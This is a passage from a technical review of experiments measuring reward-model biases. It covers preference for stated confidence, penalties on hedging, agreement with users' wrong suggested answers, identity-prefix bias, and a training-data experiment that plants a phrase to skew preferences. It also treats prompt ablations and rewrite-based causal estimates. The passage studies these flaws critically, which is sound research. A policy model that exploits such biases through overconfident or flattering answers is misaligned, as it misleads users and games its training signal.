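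However, a rejected response has only lost a comparison and may still be good. In one example of the modified data from Leng and colleagues, a user asks how to detail a car. The rejected response recommends washing the car inside and out, vacuuming, cleaning the upholstery and air vents, and polishing and waxing the paint. It is short but sensible, and the experiment gives it "Confidence: 2". A reward model that prefers a higher number here is arguably right, particularly since the prompt asks about accuracy "or" helpfulness.

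Leng and colleagues met the same problem when assembling data to retrain reward models. In one mathematics dataset, when the chosen and rejected responses had close ratings, both had often reached the same answer in different ways. They considered it misleading to reward low confidence in a correct solution, so they kept only pairs with a clear difference in rating. They did not apply this filter in their RewardBench test, as the counts for several reward models add up to all 2,985 pairs.

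Mislabelled responses probably can't explain the strongest results. If ArmoRM's preferences were all correct, about 87% of the rejected responses in RewardBench would have to deserve a high confidence rating. That is implausible because the benchmark includes reasoning problems, where a rejected response will often contain a mistake. This argument is weak for Tulu and UltraRM, whose rates are 59% and 55%.

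Comparing chosen and rejected responses is more useful for those two, because it assumes only that chosen responses deserve high confidence more often than rejected ones, not that every rejected response is wrong. If all the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones deserved high confidence, an ideal reward model would favour the high number 100% of the time for chosen responses and 50% for rejected ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. ArmoRM's gap is about 10 points, and Tulu's and UltraRM's are below 1 point. A small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, has a gap in the wrong direction, favouring the high number for 73% of chosen responses and 76% of rejected ones.

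Leng and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for high confidence regardless of quality. For ArmoRM, this is a slight overstatement. ArmoRM preferred the low number 374 times with rejected responses but only 89 times with chosen ones, so quality, or something that varies with it, had some influence, though far too little to reverse the preference in most cases.

The cleanest version of the experiment would use questions with known answers and attach both confidence numbers to a wrong answer, so that nobody has to guess whether a "rejected" response is wrong. Fein and colleagues did this with hedges.

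### How much the number is worth

A win rate measures how consistently the response with the high confidence number scores higher, but not by how much. A reward model that adds 0.01 points to every response with high confidence would have a win rate of 100%, but the effect would rarely change a ranking. The confidence-reversed comparison is a better guide to the size of the effect, because the effect has to be larger than a real difference between two responses to change their ranking.

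Suppose a reward model ranks five pairs correctly, scoring the chosen response higher by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0 points. A high confidence number raises the score by 1.0 point more than a low one. If the rejected responses get the high number and the chosen responses get the low one, the margins become −0.7, −0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The model now ranks the first two pairs incorrectly, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. If the difference were 2.0 points, it would also rank the third pair incorrectly.

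If the number changes the reward by a constant amount and the prompt has no effect of its own, the drop in accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin between zero and that amount. ArmoRM's accuracy drops by about 52 percentage points from 92%, so the number changed the reward by more than the margin in over half of the pairs that ArmoRM had ranked correctly.

InternLM2-20B-Reward starts from the same 92% accuracy as ArmoRM, and its win rates with identical responses are nearly as high, yet it loses only 30 points in the reversed comparison. The two reward models favour high numbers about equally often, but InternLM2's preference is much smaller relative to its margins, which win rates alone don't show.

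Leng and colleagues count wins but do not report the average difference in score. That average would be helpful, especially if divided by the typical margin between responses to the same prompt, since reward models use very different scales. Without it, readers can't easily predict how often the stated confidence would decide a best-of-N selection.

### Numerals, labels and other explanations

Because the responses are identical, any difference in score comes from the number, but at least three explanations would produce the results in the table. The reward model may represent "Confidence: 9" as a claim of high confidence and treat that claim as a sign of quality. It may generally score large numerals higher, perhaps because a 9 or a 10 often accompanies praise in reviews and ratings. Or it may penalise contradictions, such as an assertive answer that ends with a 1.

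The label "Confidence:" appears in both versions, so it cannot explain those results by itself. It could explain a score difference between a response that has the line and one that doesn't. The confidence-query prompt requires the line, so a reward model may give the response that includes it a higher score simply for following instructions.

Simple changes to the ending would distinguish between most of these explanations, and the table shows what each explanation would predict. The two rows with "Uncertainty" and "Reference" are proposals, and they would require changing the prompt to match the label.

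| Two endings for the same wrong answer | If the reward model favours stated confidence | If it favours large numerals |
|---|---|---|
| "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2" | 9 scores higher | 9 scores higher |
| "Uncertainty: 9" and "Uncertainty: 2" | 2 scores higher | 9 scores higher |
| "Reference: 9" and "Reference: 2" | No difference | 9 scores higher |
| "Confidence: high" and "Confidence: low" | "high" scores higher | No difference |

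A reward model may do both at once, and the reversed scale then gives an estimate of each part. Let m be the value of stated confidence and n the value of a large numeral. With the "Confidence" label the two work together, and with the "Uncertainty" label they oppose each other:

"Confidence" difference = m + n

"Uncertainty" difference = n − m

If the average differences are 1.2 and −0.4 points, then n = 0.4 and m = 0.8, so a third of the original effect comes from the numeral. The calculation assumes that the reward model handles both labels equally well, which may be false if confidence ratings are more common in its training data than uncertainty ratings. With the meaningless label, "Reference: 9" should beat "Reference: 2" by about 0.4 points. A very different result would mean that the two effects do not simply add.

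Another proposal is to add a neutral ending, because Leng and colleagues' design can't distinguish a reward for high numbers from a penalty for low ones. Suppose a response scores 3.0 with "Confidence: 5", 3.1 with "Confidence: 9" and 1.9 with "Confidence: 2". The difference between high and low is 1.2 points, but nearly all of it is a penalty for the low number. A closing line without a number, such as "End of response", would show how the response scores when it states no confidence. This would work only with a prompt that doesn't ask for a rating, because otherwise the response would be ignoring an instruction.

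None of these endings would separate a preference for stated confidence from a dislike of contradictions. To do that, an experimenter could add the high and the low number to hesitant answers. If the version with the low number then scores higher, consistency matters more than confidence. The position of the confidence statement may also matter, because the number sits right next to the last token, where reward models usually compute the score. Moving the statement to the start of the response would test whether placing it at the end makes the effect larger.

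As a control on the context, Leng and colleagues repeated the comparisons without the confidence-query prompt. The response with the high confidence score still tended to win, but the effect was weaker. The prompt needs separate treatment because removing it changes both the meaning of the score and the request the response answers.

### Hedges on correct and incorrect answers

Fein and colleagues replaced the number with ordinary language and the preference labels with known answers. They drew questions from four sets: grade-school mathematics; MMLU, a broad academic test; BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks; and PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are designed to be believable. They tested five reward models: three from the second Skywork generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa.

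Their ideal ordering, given earlier, places correct answers above incorrect ones regardless of hedging. The comparison between a hedged correct answer and a direct incorrect one matters most in practice, because it shows whether the reward model scores correctness above confident wording.

Adding the hedge lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model, 27.1 for the Skywork model built on Llama, 23.1 for the one built on Qwen3-8B and 22.6 for the AllenAI model. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell by only 9.4 points, but it was already about 50%, or chance, without the hedge, so the smaller drop doesn't indicate better judgement.

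The results for individual question sets are more striking than the average. In 15 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four question sets, the hedged correct answer lost to the direct incorrect answer more often than it won.

When both versions gave the same incorrect answer, the hedged one should have scored higher. With the Skywork model built on Llama, it did so on 0.7% of the mathematics questions and 10.0% of the BigBench questions, and the other two sets fell in between. The hedged version scored higher more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations, the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA (62.6%). This test is the closest counterpart to Leng and colleagues' comparison of a rejected response with itself. It avoids the problem that a rejected response may still be good, because the answers here are known to be incorrect.

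Fein and colleagues also compared the penalty on questions where the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly with the penalty on questions where it did not. On MMLU, the Skywork model built on Llama penalised hedging almost as often in both groups. It scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second, where a reward model might reasonably tolerate a hedge. The AllenAI model on PlausibleQA was again the exception, with rates of 84.6% and 23.5%.

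A hedge is a less precise cue than a number. The direct version reads "The answer is" followed by the answer. The hedged version adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which makes a very short response seven words longer and shifts it to the first person. Length is therefore a possible confound, though it is unlikely to explain preferences this close to unanimous. Another control that has only been proposed is a neutral opening of the same length, such as "In reply to the question given above", to measure the effect of the extra words.

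Reward scores may not rise steadily with assertiveness. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how language models express uncertainty, describes an earlier test in which reward models scored plain statements above statements with words that stress certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. The negative sign means little because reward scores have no fixed zero, but the order of plain and emphatic statements is informative. If emphasis lowers the score and a high confidence rating raises it, "prefers confidence" is too simple a description. The effects may differ because the confidence-query prompt asks for a rating, while the emphasis was unrequested.

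### Confidence words and the calibration of reward models

Fein and colleagues also ran a test much closer to Leng and colleagues' original, but with the endings "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high". They avoided numbers because they had found that some reward models are biased towards particular points on a numerical rating scale. They give no figures for this bias, so we cannot estimate how much of the effect in Leng and colleagues' experiment comes from the numerals, but the bias is a good reason to have the numeral controls.

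Fein and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how far a reward model favours high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and lower confidence when it can't. For each question, they checked whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then attached each of the three endings to the correct answer and recorded which one scored highest. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the reward model had got the question right. A correlation of 1 would be perfect calibration, and 0 would mean that the two were uncorrelated.

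The Skywork model built on Llama had the highest correlation, at 0.350, followed by the AllenAI model at 0.271, the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B at 0.182, the smallest Skywork model at 0.068, and the DeBERTa model at 0.001. Even the highest correlation is modest, since its square means it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks.

A low correlation does not show that a reward model is biased towards high confidence. A model that picks "high" for nearly every question will have a correlation close to zero, but so will one that picks among the three endings at random. Distinguishing them requires knowing how often each ending won. A reward model could also favour "high" most of the time and still have a positive correlation, if the exceptions fall mainly on questions that it gets wrong. The Skywork model built on Llama may be such a case, as it has the best calibration of the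 five and one of the largest penalties for hedging.

This measure also differs from Leng and colleagues' in what it counts as correct. The endings are attached to correct answers, which always deserve high confidence. Yet a reward model improves its correlation by favouring "low" for a correct answer it failed to recognise, even though that answer deserves a high rating. The test therefore measures whether the preferred confidence level follows the reward model's own ability. Comparing a wrong answer with itself at different confidence levels remains the more direct test for a bias.

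Both studies avoid confounds by adding confidence statements to responses that somebody else wrote. But a policy may state confidence in other ways and in other places. Lamparth and colleagues suggest relating the responses' scores to their stated confidence within each prompt, adjusting for length. They expect a positive relation but have not run the analysis. If the responses came from a policy, they would contain the kinds of confidence statement that reward models score in training. But the policy would also set its own confidence levels, so correctness would again be a confound.

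## Removing or changing the prompt

In the confidence experiment, every response followed a prompt that requested a confidence score. This prompt might itself have caused the reward models' preference for high confidence scores, because it presents the score as information about the response. When Leng and colleagues repeated the four comparisons without the prompt, the preference weakened but did not disappear.

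A prompt ablation removes or changes the prompt but keeps the responses the same. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the prompt, though interpreting that difference takes more care.

### The confidence experiment as a two-by-two design

Together, the original experiment and the rerun vary two things, the number and the prompt. These invented scores for a single response show how the two can combine:

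| | No confidence line | "Confidence: 2" | "Confidence: 9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the confidence-query prompt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Without the prompt | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The last two columns form a two-by-two design. Changing the 2 to a 9 adds 1.2 points with the prompt and 0.4 points without it. Statisticians call the difference between the two effects an interaction:

interaction = [r(prompt, 9) − r(prompt, 2)] − [r(no prompt, 9) − r(no prompt, 2)] = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

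Leng and colleagues' result shows that the prompt amplifies the preference but is not its sole cause. If it were the sole cause, the effect without the prompt would be zero and the interaction would be 1.2. The interaction would be zero if the prompt made no difference. The observed interaction falls between these two values.

Both 1.2 and 0.4 points are effects of the number on the score, in different contexts, so the design doesn't support calling the 0.4 the real bias and the other 0.8 an artefact of the prompt. A developer who trains a policy on prompts that ask for confidence has to deal with the larger effect, while the smaller one applies if the prompts never mention confidence.

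The ablation also can't show why the prompt has this influence. The prompt contains a request for a rating, a scale, a description of what the rating refers to and a required format, and the ablation removes all four at once. Without the scale, the number is ambiguous, which could shrink the effect even if the reward model rewarded stated confidence just as much. A team could separate these explanations by deleting one part of the prompt at a time. An unrelated system prompt of the same length would also be a useful control, in case any long system prompt has a similar influence.

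Leng and colleagues note that the usual reward model training data rarely includes prompts that ask for a confidence score or responses that state one, so the amplification probably doesn't come from training on many such examples. It may come from a more general tendency to give weight to whatever the system prompt mentions.

Their results are counts of wins, which can hide an interaction. Suppose the number's effect is normally distributed across responses, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An average effect of 1.2 points then gives a win rate of 88%, and an average of 0.4 gives 66%. But if removing the prompt cut the average from 1.2 points to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 point to a third of a point, the win rate would stay at 88%.

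The rerun also makes the confidence-reversed comparison easier to interpret, because without the prompt, a loss of accuracy can come only from the confidence line and the numbers.

### Following the requested format

In the invented scores, adding "Confidence: 2" raises the score by 1.0 point when the prompt requires a confidence line, even though the number is low. When the prompt doesn't ask for a rating, the same line lowers the score by 0.4.

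Any reward for following the format cancels when both responses carry a confidence line, as they do in Leng and colleagues' comparisons of a response with itself. It doesn't cancel when only one response has the line. An experimenter who compared only "Confidence: 9" with no line would find an effect of 2.2 points with the prompt and zero without it, and might conclude that the prompt had created the whole preference. Comparing 9 with 2 shows that a preference for the higher number remains without the prompt.

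### Raw scores under different prompts

Removing the prompt in the example also raises the score of the response without a confidence line, from 1.0 to 2.5. This increase is weak evidence that the reward model rates the response more highly, because each prompt can add an arbitrary amount to the scores of all its responses, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) also points out. The interaction avoids this problem because the amount each prompt adds cancels within its own pair of brackets.

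In practice, these prompt-level amounts can help identify the prompts with better responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) selected the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses. The subtraction leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

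Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also rescore each response under a generic instruction, under wrong prompts and under three paraphrases of its own prompt. A response may score lower under a wrong prompt because the two don't match, or because the new prompt shifts every response's score by the same amount. Scoring at least two responses under both prompts and comparing the difference between their scores rules out the second explanation.

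### Scoring a solution without its question

The most drastic ablation removes the user's question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models were trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, rather than on preference pairs like the models discussed so far. The score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so it has a fixed scale and raw changes are easier to interpret. Some of the models, called process reward models, score every step, and for these Xu and colleagues used the last step's score.

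They sampled 32 solutions per question and measured the absolute change in score after several edits. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing half the solution or everything except the final answer. It also changed them less than swapping in a question from another problem or randomizing the question's numbers.

They also used the altered inputs for best-of-N sampling. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved, averaged across four problem sets. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8.

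| Reward model | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess the coherence of a solution and that the question matters little. The Skywork rows are weak evidence for this, because selection adds only 2.1 and 3.0 points even with the question, so there is little gain to lose. Chance also affects differences this small. When the smaller Skywork model chose among eight solutions, it did better on one of the four sets without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%). The first Llama model is more informative because it adds 10.4 points with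 the question and 7.4 without it. Removing the question therefore removes almost 30% of the gain, which is more than the "minor" loss that Xu and colleagues describe.

The last column is even stronger evidence against the idea that the question matters little. A reward model that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whichever question it was given. With the wrong question, both Llama models gave worse results than using no reward model, so they clearly use the question when it is provided.

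Reward models can do fairly well without the prompt because solutions often repeat the problem. If a solution begins "Each box holds 12 eggs, so 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 = 50," a reader can reconstruct most of the question and see that the multiplication is wrong. A correct solution to the same problem should score higher with or without the prompt, so getting the same ranking after removing it is not evidence of a fault.

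Removing or changing the question should affect a reward model's ranking of two responses only if the question contains information that decides between them. Suppose the question asks how many eggs are left after 7 break. One solution stops at the total of 60, and another subtracts 7 to get 53. Both are sound arithmetic, but only the second answers the question, so a reward model that sees the question and still scores them equally is making an error. Testing for this error requires pairs of coherent solutions where only the question determines which is correct.

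Replacing the numbers in the question comes closer to such a test, because it usually makes a correct solution wrong. On grade-school problems, this edit changed scores more than the other two edits to the question. A good reward model should give originally correct solutions much lower scores after this edit, but Xu and colleagues report absolute changes, which don't distinguish rises from falls. Signed changes, reported separately for originally correct and incorrect solutions, would show whether the reward models responded in the right direction.

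### Prompts that should change the ranking

Some tests are designed so that the correct ranking depends on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each item has four responses in different styles. A language model writes a separate prompt for each response, expressing the preference that the response satisfies, so the best response to one prompt is the wrong choice for the other three.

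Testing the same two responses with two prompts, one that favours response A and one that favours response B, removes general quality as a confound. A reward model that ignores the prompt scores the same response higher both times, so it is right exactly once and its accuracy is 50%, regardless of the responses' quality.

The best reward model in the benchmark's published comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 70.0% accuracy, and the Skywork model built on Llama reached 68.0%. If every pair appears with both of its prompts, an accuracy of 70% means that the model ranks between 40% and 70% of the pairs correctly under both stated preferences. The benchmark also includes two paraphrases of each prompt, which should leave the ranking unchanged.

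Some developers have deliberately made scores depend on the prompt. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "conditional reward model" that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference data. The developers wanted one reward model to apply different standards in different domains, whereas others had trained several models. If removing the system prompt changes such a model's ranking, the model may be working as intended, so an ablation needs a standard for the correct ranking under each prompt.

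A prompt that doesn't state the standard for judging responses can make a reward model look much worse than it is. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, into preference pairs by presenting each item as a response to the same question. In one part of the dataset, each pair contains two situations, and the more pleasant one counts as correct. INF-ORM-70B, a reward model that once led the RewardBench leaderboard, chose correctly only 41.7% of the time, worse than guessing. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, its accuracy rose to 69.3%.

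The change was even larger for pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. INF-ORM-70B rose from 39.4% with the constant question to 99.6% with an explicit instruction. The five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely ranged from 39.4% to 89.3% with the constant question and from 95.9% to 99.6% with the instruction. The constant question doesn't ask for a pleasant event, so a description of an unpleasant one is not a bad answer to it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the low results come from the format of the test and are not evidence about ethical judgement.

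The verdicts of general-purpose models used as judges also depend on how the prompt states the task. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), such a model judged whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. A stricter prompt mainly raised the model's standard for success, which made its verdicts of success 9.1 percentage points more reliable and its verdicts of failure 4.4 points less reliable than under a more lenient prompt.

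### When the user suggests an answer

A user can also add information that should not change the ranking, such as a wrong guess at the answer. Fein and colleagues inserted a suggested answer into the user's message and recorded how often each reward model favored a response that matched it. All the responses share the same prompt, so the suggestion changes the ranking only if it affects some responses' scores more than others'.

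Fein and colleagues kept only the questions for which the reward model scored the correct option highest when there was no suggestion. Giving weight to the user's opinion may be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the answer by itself, but switching to the user's wrong answer is an error when it can. They selected questions separately for each reward model, so they did not test all five models on exactly the same questions.

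| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, smallest | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Agreement with wrong suggestions should be zero, but it ranges from 24% to 63%. The AllenAI model almost always agrees with users when they are right and does so more than half the time when they are wrong, as expected from a reward model that favours agreement.

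The DeBERTa model's results need a different explanation. It had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, but when the user suggested the correct answer, it agreed only 60.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy on such questions is close to chance, so many of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt could have reversed. The Skywork model built on Llama has a milder form of this problem, failing to agree with a correct suggestion on 10.7% of the questions.

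Some of the agreement with wrong suggestions could therefore come from instability. A useful control would add a sentence of similar length that suggests no answer, such as "I have been thinking about this question." The error rate with the wrong suggestion minus the error rate with the neutral sentence would be a better estimate of the suggestion's effect.

### Statements of identity before a response

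In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models respond to a statement such as "I am a woman." They describe the effect as a response to small changes in the query, but their experiments add the statement to the start of the response, which makes it a cue in the same sense as a confidence line. They used explicit statements as a controlled stand-in for demographic information that might appear elsewhere in a conversation.

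Their reward models read both responses at once. The input contains the question q, then one response and then the other, and the reward model S returns a single score for the whole text. The researchers then swap the responses and score the text again. The first response wins if the original order scores higher:

M(q, a₁, a₂) = 1 if S(q, a₁, a₂) > S(q, a₂, a₁), and 0 otherwise

They define two measures for a pair of prefixes p₁ and p₂. Auto-influence compares an answer a with itself under different prefixes:

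auto-influence = size of [average of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a) − 0.5]

An unbiased reward model would score zero, and the maximum is 0.5. Cross-influence is the change in accuracy when p₁ goes on the preferred answer and p₂ on the other:

cross-influence = size of [accuracy with p₁ and p₂ − accuracy without prefixes]

The two measures correspond to Leng and colleagues' comparison of a response with itself and their confidence-reversed comparison.

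Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on posts from four Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from upvotes, and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They started from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Their most detailed results are for Llama 2 7B trained on a legal advice forum. This reward model preferred an answer beginning with "I am a woman." to the same answer without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer beginning with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." 79.4% of the time.

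The next table shows how the gender prefixes changed the same reward model's accuracy, in percentage points from a baseline of about 79%.

| Prefix on the preferred answer | Other answer: no prefix | Other answer: "I am a man." | Other answer: "I am a woman." |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0 | −3.7 | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | +1.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | +9.0 | +5.8 | −0.1 |

Accuracy barely changes when both answers have the same prefix, so the prefixes do not generally disrupt the reward model. Comparing "woman" with "man" also isolates gender better than comparing either with no prefix, because an unprefixed answer lacks both a gender and any personal statement. An 18-point loss is large, but an almost universal preference for one prefix still reverses only a minority of the rankings.

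On the Reddit data, the reward models generally scored answers with the "woman" prefix above those with the "man" prefix and ranked answers with no prefix last. On Anthropic's data, where language models wrote the responses, the reward models scored responses with no prefix highest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a claim to be human looks unnatural before a machine-written response.

To find where the preferences came from, they also asked the original language models, without any reward training, which response was better. These models differed in their preferences; for example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B favoured "hispanic" over "white". After training on the Reddit data, the reward models were much more alike, which points to the preference data as the main source. The comparison is not exact, because the original models gave their preference as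 the probability of the next token ("1" or "2") and the reward models gave theirs as a score. It also doesn't show which feature of the data led the reward models to favour "woman".

An experiment with a planted phrase gives more direct evidence that this kind of preference can come from data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then spread the phrase across chosen and rejected test responses alike. A standard reward model trained on the altered data averaged 59.2% accuracy, 11.4 points below one trained on the original data. The underlying language model had already learned to use the phrase, so the preference pairs may not explain the whole drop.

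Kumar and colleagues' results do not show what would happen if users stated their identity in the prompt. Both answers would then follow the same statement, so a general preference for "I am a woman." would raise both scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. A relevant test would compare how the reward model ranks two fixed answers when the user's message includes "I am a woman." and when it includes "I am a man." Some changes in ranking could be correct, since the best answer to a medical question can depend on the patient's sex.

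### Chat templates and end markers

Every reward model also needs its input in a particular format. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the response. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the reward model computes the score from the last token, a special end-of-sequence token after the response. Because formats differ between reward models, the researchers used each developer's default settings where these existed and RewardBench's settings otherwise.

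If a program leaves out the end token, such a reward model may compute the score from whatever token comes last, which in the confidence experiment could be the digit itself. This could change the margin between two responses if the effect depends on the last word or digit, because only an effect that is the same for every response cancels out. To measure the effect, a team can score the same pairs with and without the end token and count how many rankings change.

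For a DPO model, the implicit reward adds up contributions from all the tokens in the response, so including the end token adds one more term:

β ln [π(end | x, y) / π_ref(end | x, y)]

The end token's term is large if training made the model much more likely to stop after that response. Two teams could therefore get different margins from the same DPO model if only one includes the end token.

Templates can also make reward models harder to compare. Tulu 2's template has no place for a system prompt, so the confidence-query prompt went in the user's message, which may partly explain Tulu's weak preference for high numbers. Putting the prompt in the user's message for every reward model would remove this difference in placement.

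The type of processor and the numerical precision used to compute scores seem to matter much less. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed the processor type and raised the precision for three reward models, the new scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the old ones on the same responses.

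## Rewriting a response to change one attribute

An experimenter can add "Confidence: 9" to the end of a response without changing the rest. Tone, complexity and vagueness run through the whole text, so changing them means rewriting it. To make an explanation of photosynthesis less technical, a writer has to choose new words, split sentences and perhaps drop a detail. Researchers usually use a language model for this, which can rewrite thousands of responses cheaply but tends to change other things too. It may correct the spelling, tidy the formatting or add a friendly opening, and any of these off-target changes may affect the reward model's score.

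Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call a perfect rewrite of this kind intractable and treat a language model's rewrites as approximations. A measurement based on these rewrites therefore needs some way to remove the error they introduce.

### Treatment effects

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. For every response, imagine two versions that are identical except for the attribute: y(1), which has it, and y(0), which lacks it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use three averages from the statistics of experiments:

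ATE (average treatment effect) = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) over all responses

ATT (effect on the treated) = the same average over responses that originally have the attribute

ATU (effect on the untreated) = the same average over responses that originally lack it

The average effect of jargon can differ between responses that contain it and responses that don't. Removing jargon from an answer for specialists might lower the reward by 0.6 points, while adding jargon to an answer for a child might raise it by only 0.2. If 60% of the responses contain jargon, the ATE is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The ATU of 0.2 is the relevant figure for a policy that writes plainly now but could learn to use jargon.

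A dataset contains only one version of each response, either with the attribute or without it. The naive estimate uses other responses in place of the missing version, but these differ in many ways. A rewrite is a much closer substitute, though it is still hard to change only the attribute. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of humour in film scripts, which tends to come with optimism and positive emotion. They distinguish the isolated effect of humour alone from its natural effect, which includes whatever usually accompanies it. A test for reward bias requires the isolated effect, but a language model asked to make a text funnier will probably make it more cheerful as well.

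### One rewrite or two

Write Re(y, 0) for the result of asking a language model to rewrite y without the attribute, and Re(y, 1) for a rewrite with it. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas below leave it out. The obvious estimate compares the original with one rewrite:

if y has the attribute: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y)

Suppose the attribute adds 0.5 points to a response's score. The original response has the attribute, is full of typos and scores 1.5. The language model removes the attribute, which lowers the score by 0.5, but also fixes the typos, which raises it by 0.8, so the rewrite scores 1.8. The single-rewrite estimate of the attribute's effect is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, which has the wrong sign.

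Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original attribute value, and to compare the two rewrites:

if y has the attribute: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In the example, the second rewrite restores the attribute and has no typos left to fix, so it scores 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The double-rewrite estimate is 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, which is the correct value. The estimate does not use the original's score.

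The full procedure, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has four steps:

1. Label each response as having or lacking the attribute, using a classifier if there are no labels.
2. Rewrite each response to the opposite value, then rewrite the result back.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
4. Average the differences over responses that originally had the attribute to estimate the ATT, and over the rest to estimate the ATU. Weight these two averages by the groups' shares of the data to estimate the ATE.

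A single rewrite can give a correct ATE by luck. For a response that lacks the attribute, the typo fixes push the estimate up instead of down, to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. If half the responses have the attribute, the average of −0.3 and 1.3 is 0.5, even though both parts are wrong. More generally, if the fixes are worth the same in both groups,

error in the single-rewrite ATE = value of the fixes × (share without the attribute − share with it)

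If only a quarter of the responses have the attribute, the error is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4 points.

### The assumptions and the theorem

Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts: the attribute W; features Z that rewriting does not change, such as topic and language; and features ξ that rewriting may change, such as punctuation and word choice. They make two assumptions.

One assumption is that the off-target features of a rewrite do not depend on its direction. GPT-4o, the language model that does the rewriting, should introduce its own typical wording and punctuation whether it adds the attribute or removes it. Formally, the off-target features ξ of each rewrite are a new random draw from the same distribution.

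The other is that off-target features add to the score separately from everything else:

r = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Their theorem states that if these assumptions hold, scores are bounded, and responses of both kinds are sampled independently, then all three RATE estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The typical error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows.

The proof is short. For a response that has the attribute, let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the off-target features after the first and second rewrites. The double-rewrite difference is

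[A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)]

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) cancel on average. This leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), which is the true effect because two ideal versions would share the same ξ. Averaging over these responses gives the ATT. The same argument works for the ATU, and the ATE is a weighted average of the two. The estimate for any one response can still be far off, because B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) may differ for that response.

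Suppose that rewriting away from the attribute also adds polish worth 0.3 points, which the rewrite back removes. The first rewrite then scores 2.1 instead of 1.8, the second still scores 2.3, and the estimate falls to 0.2. Using more responses would not help, because each one has the same error. If the second rewrite kept the polish, it would score 2.6 and the estimate would return to 0.5. The method therefore assumes that the two finished texts differ only in the attribute, and it does not matter which rewrite made a change.

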